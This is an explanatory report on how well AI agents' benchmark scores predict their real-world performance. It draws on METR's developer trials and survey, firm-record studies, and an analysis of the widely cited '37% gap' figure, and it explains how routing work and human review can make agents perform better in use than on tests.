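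Mistakes are easier to catch and reverse in some deployments than in others. A software maintainer can reject an agent's faulty change before anyone uses it, and can usually undo one that gets through. If a retailer's agent pays the wrong person without review, the money may be gone. Evidence that agents help programmers who check the agents' work is therefore weak evidence about how agents perform alone.

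### Developers at work

METR has also measured how AI affects developers doing their own work. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Fortune reported that the 16 developers had expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

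At the time, the best models could complete about 40% to 52% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified by themselves. That may seem hard to reconcile with a slowdown, but a success rate doesn't include the time people spend giving instructions and checking the result. Suppose a task takes *h* minutes by hand, the developer spends *c* minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the developer starts again after each failure, the expected time with AI is

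$$c + (1-p)h$$

If developers redo failed tasks by hand, an AI agent saves time on average only when instructing it and checking its work takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand. For a task that takes an hour by hand and an agent that succeeds half the time, the break-even point is 30 minutes. With 15 minutes of instructing and checking, the average time per task falls to 45 minutes, but with 40 minutes it rises to 70. An agent can therefore help one developer and slow another down, even though its benchmark score is the same. This formula is only a rough guide because, in practice, developers can reuse parts of a failed attempt or do something else while the agent works.

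METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the results are hard to interpret. For the ten developers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (range from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

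The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR (2026) that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Time spent on tasks was also hard to measure, because developers who ran agents in the background often worked on something else while they waited.

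*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, supports this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers are even partly right about where AI helps, a trial missing those tasks will underestimate the benefit.

METR later gave all participants the same task in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026). They had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

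The pilot compared people working with different models, which is closer to the retailer's choice between models A and B than a comparison of AI with no AI. Participants also couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI. But the pilot can't show how either model would do alone, and it used only one task. The difference might be much smaller on a task with less room for improvement.

### What workers report and what companies record

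Surveys are much cheaper than trials but less reliable. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, while the median answer for speed was 3 times. Value can rise less than speed because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard that a project doesn't need.

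Several findings give good reason to doubt the size of these gains. In the first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. Of the seven people in the survey who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, METR could see public work from two and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier results, reported the smallest gains of any group. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

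Studies based on company records don't have to rely on people's impressions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million records of coding, project management and meetings from 718 firms. It compares changes at firms that had adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. This removes trends that affect every firm, but the comparison would be distorted if, for example, a firm reorganized its teams at the same time as it adopted AI.

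Coding assistants and agents both increased coding productivity, but only part of that gain showed up in the amount of software the firms produced. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The maintainers in METR's artificial review had found similar faults, so the two studies support each other. They also suggest that a higher benchmark score may not increase a firm's output much if its reviewers are already overloaded.

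*Measuring agents in production* (Pan et al., 2025) studied 86 deployed agents and found that teams generally preferred simple designs with fixed steps and relied more on people than on automatic benchmarks to evaluate the agents. Lu and colleagues asked 27 companies with AI products about their testing. Seventeen had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product, seven had no explicit criteria, and 19 left testing to developers as a side task. Many companies may therefore not have measured their results well enough to tell whether benchmark scores predicted them.

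### Benchmark scores paired with live results

The most direct test would be to run several agents on a benchmark, then randomly assign real requests to the same agents and compare the results. None of the studies above did this. METR, like Chen and Stratton, measured how AI affected people's work, but not whether higher-scoring agents helped more. None of the studies compared agents' scores on a function-calling suite such as BFCL, or a customer-service benchmark such as τ-bench, with the same agents' success rates in live use.

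RehearsalBench and Hsu and Arnesen's study come closer, but they cover code changes at real companies and safety at OpenAI, so the retailer can't use either to predict whether model A will settle more refunds than model B.

For a proper comparison, someone would have to check about 1,000 live requests per agent. That would give the retailer an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the two agents really settle 61% and 55% of refunds. Testing whether the benchmark ranks agents correctly in general would require more than two agents.

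Companies that sell agents can best make such comparisons because they have both benchmark scores and live results, but they also have a commercial reason to publish the ones that make their products look good. Even independent researchers often depend on companies for data. Chen and Stratton got theirs from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. Jellyfish checked the paper only for confidential information, but it decided to provide the data. Some of Lu's co-authors work at companies, and their partners chose which tasks to share.

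### The "37% gap"

A widely repeated figure that appears to supply the missing comparison puts the gap between agents' performance in laboratory benchmarks and in deployment at 37%. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, a vendor's blog post, gives this figure and links it to production data from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AI Accelerator Institute also presents it as a research result.

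*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) cites a 37% gap between laboratory and production performance, but takes the figure from earlier research at AWS, which it attributes to "Liu et al." The paper proposes a framework called CLEAR, for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Mehta tested six agents on 300 business tasks but did not measure the gap between laboratory and production.

*Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues at AWS, 2024) compared a single agent with a team of agents in simulations, not in production. It used 30 invented scenarios in each of three fields. Language models played the users and produced the results of the tool calls, and another model judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

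| Scenarios | Single agent | Team of agents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Mortgages | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Software | 53% | 90% | 37 |

The 37-percentage-point difference is between two designs in the same simulated test and amounts to 11 of 30 scenarios. It is the largest of three differences, and it does not measure how agents perform when companies use them.

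Mehta also reports that the CLEAR score predicts "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. "Production success" here means ratings from 15 people who lead AI deployments, who looked at the agents' results and scored their readiness on a five-point scale. Nobody deployed the agents to check these ratings, but the ratings are useful evidence about what buyers want. The experts put reliability first.

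The gap in a real deployment may be larger or smaller than 37%, depending on the agent, the benchmark and the work. In some deployments, the agent would perform better than it did on the benchmark.

### Why agents can do better in use than in tests

An agent can succeed more often in real work than on a benchmark because companies can choose which work to give it. A benchmark usually includes hard cases to separate strong agents from weak ones, but a retailer can send only routine refunds to its agent and leave the rest to employees. Suppose half of the benchmark's requests are routine and half are unusual, and the agent gets 90% of the routine ones right and 40% of the unusual ones. It scores 65% on the benchmark, but the same agent has a 90% success rate in real work if it handles only routine requests.

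Employees can then catch some of the remaining mistakes. Out of 500 routine refunds, the agent would get 50 wrong. If an employee checked every case and corrected 40 of the mistakes, customers would get the right result 98% of the time. That figure describes the agent and the employee together, on the easier half of the requests, so comparing it with the 65% wouldn't show that the benchmark had underestimated the agent.

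Agents with almost the same score can need different amounts of human checking. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes judging agents by whether they reach a required level of reliability with an acceptable amount of human oversight and cost. In a test of 16 systems on 750 clinical audit cases, two systems scored only 0.3 points apart when they worked alone but had quite different trade-offs between reliability and oversight. This was another test on prepared cases, so it does not show how carefully busy employees would check the work.

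Workers also learn which tasks suit an agent. Some developers in METR's second trial said they had changed the kind of work they did to suit AI's strengths. This makes agents more useful but their success rate in real work harder to compare with a benchmark score. An agent that succeeds on 90% of the tasks people give it may still fail on most of the tasks they keep for themselves.

Benchmarks sometimes underestimate an agent. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which overly strict grading on CORE-Bench lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%. They also describe cybersecurity agents that kept improving as researchers let them use more tokens. A company that gives an agent more time and better tools than a benchmark does may get better results from the same model, though it will pay more for each task.

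Finally, the agents that stay in use are a selected group. If a company tries five agents and keeps the one that works, it will report a success, and a survey of deployed agents will probably miss the other four. Pan and colleagues' 86 agents can show what deployed systems have in common, but not how likely an agent with a good benchmark score is to end up in use.
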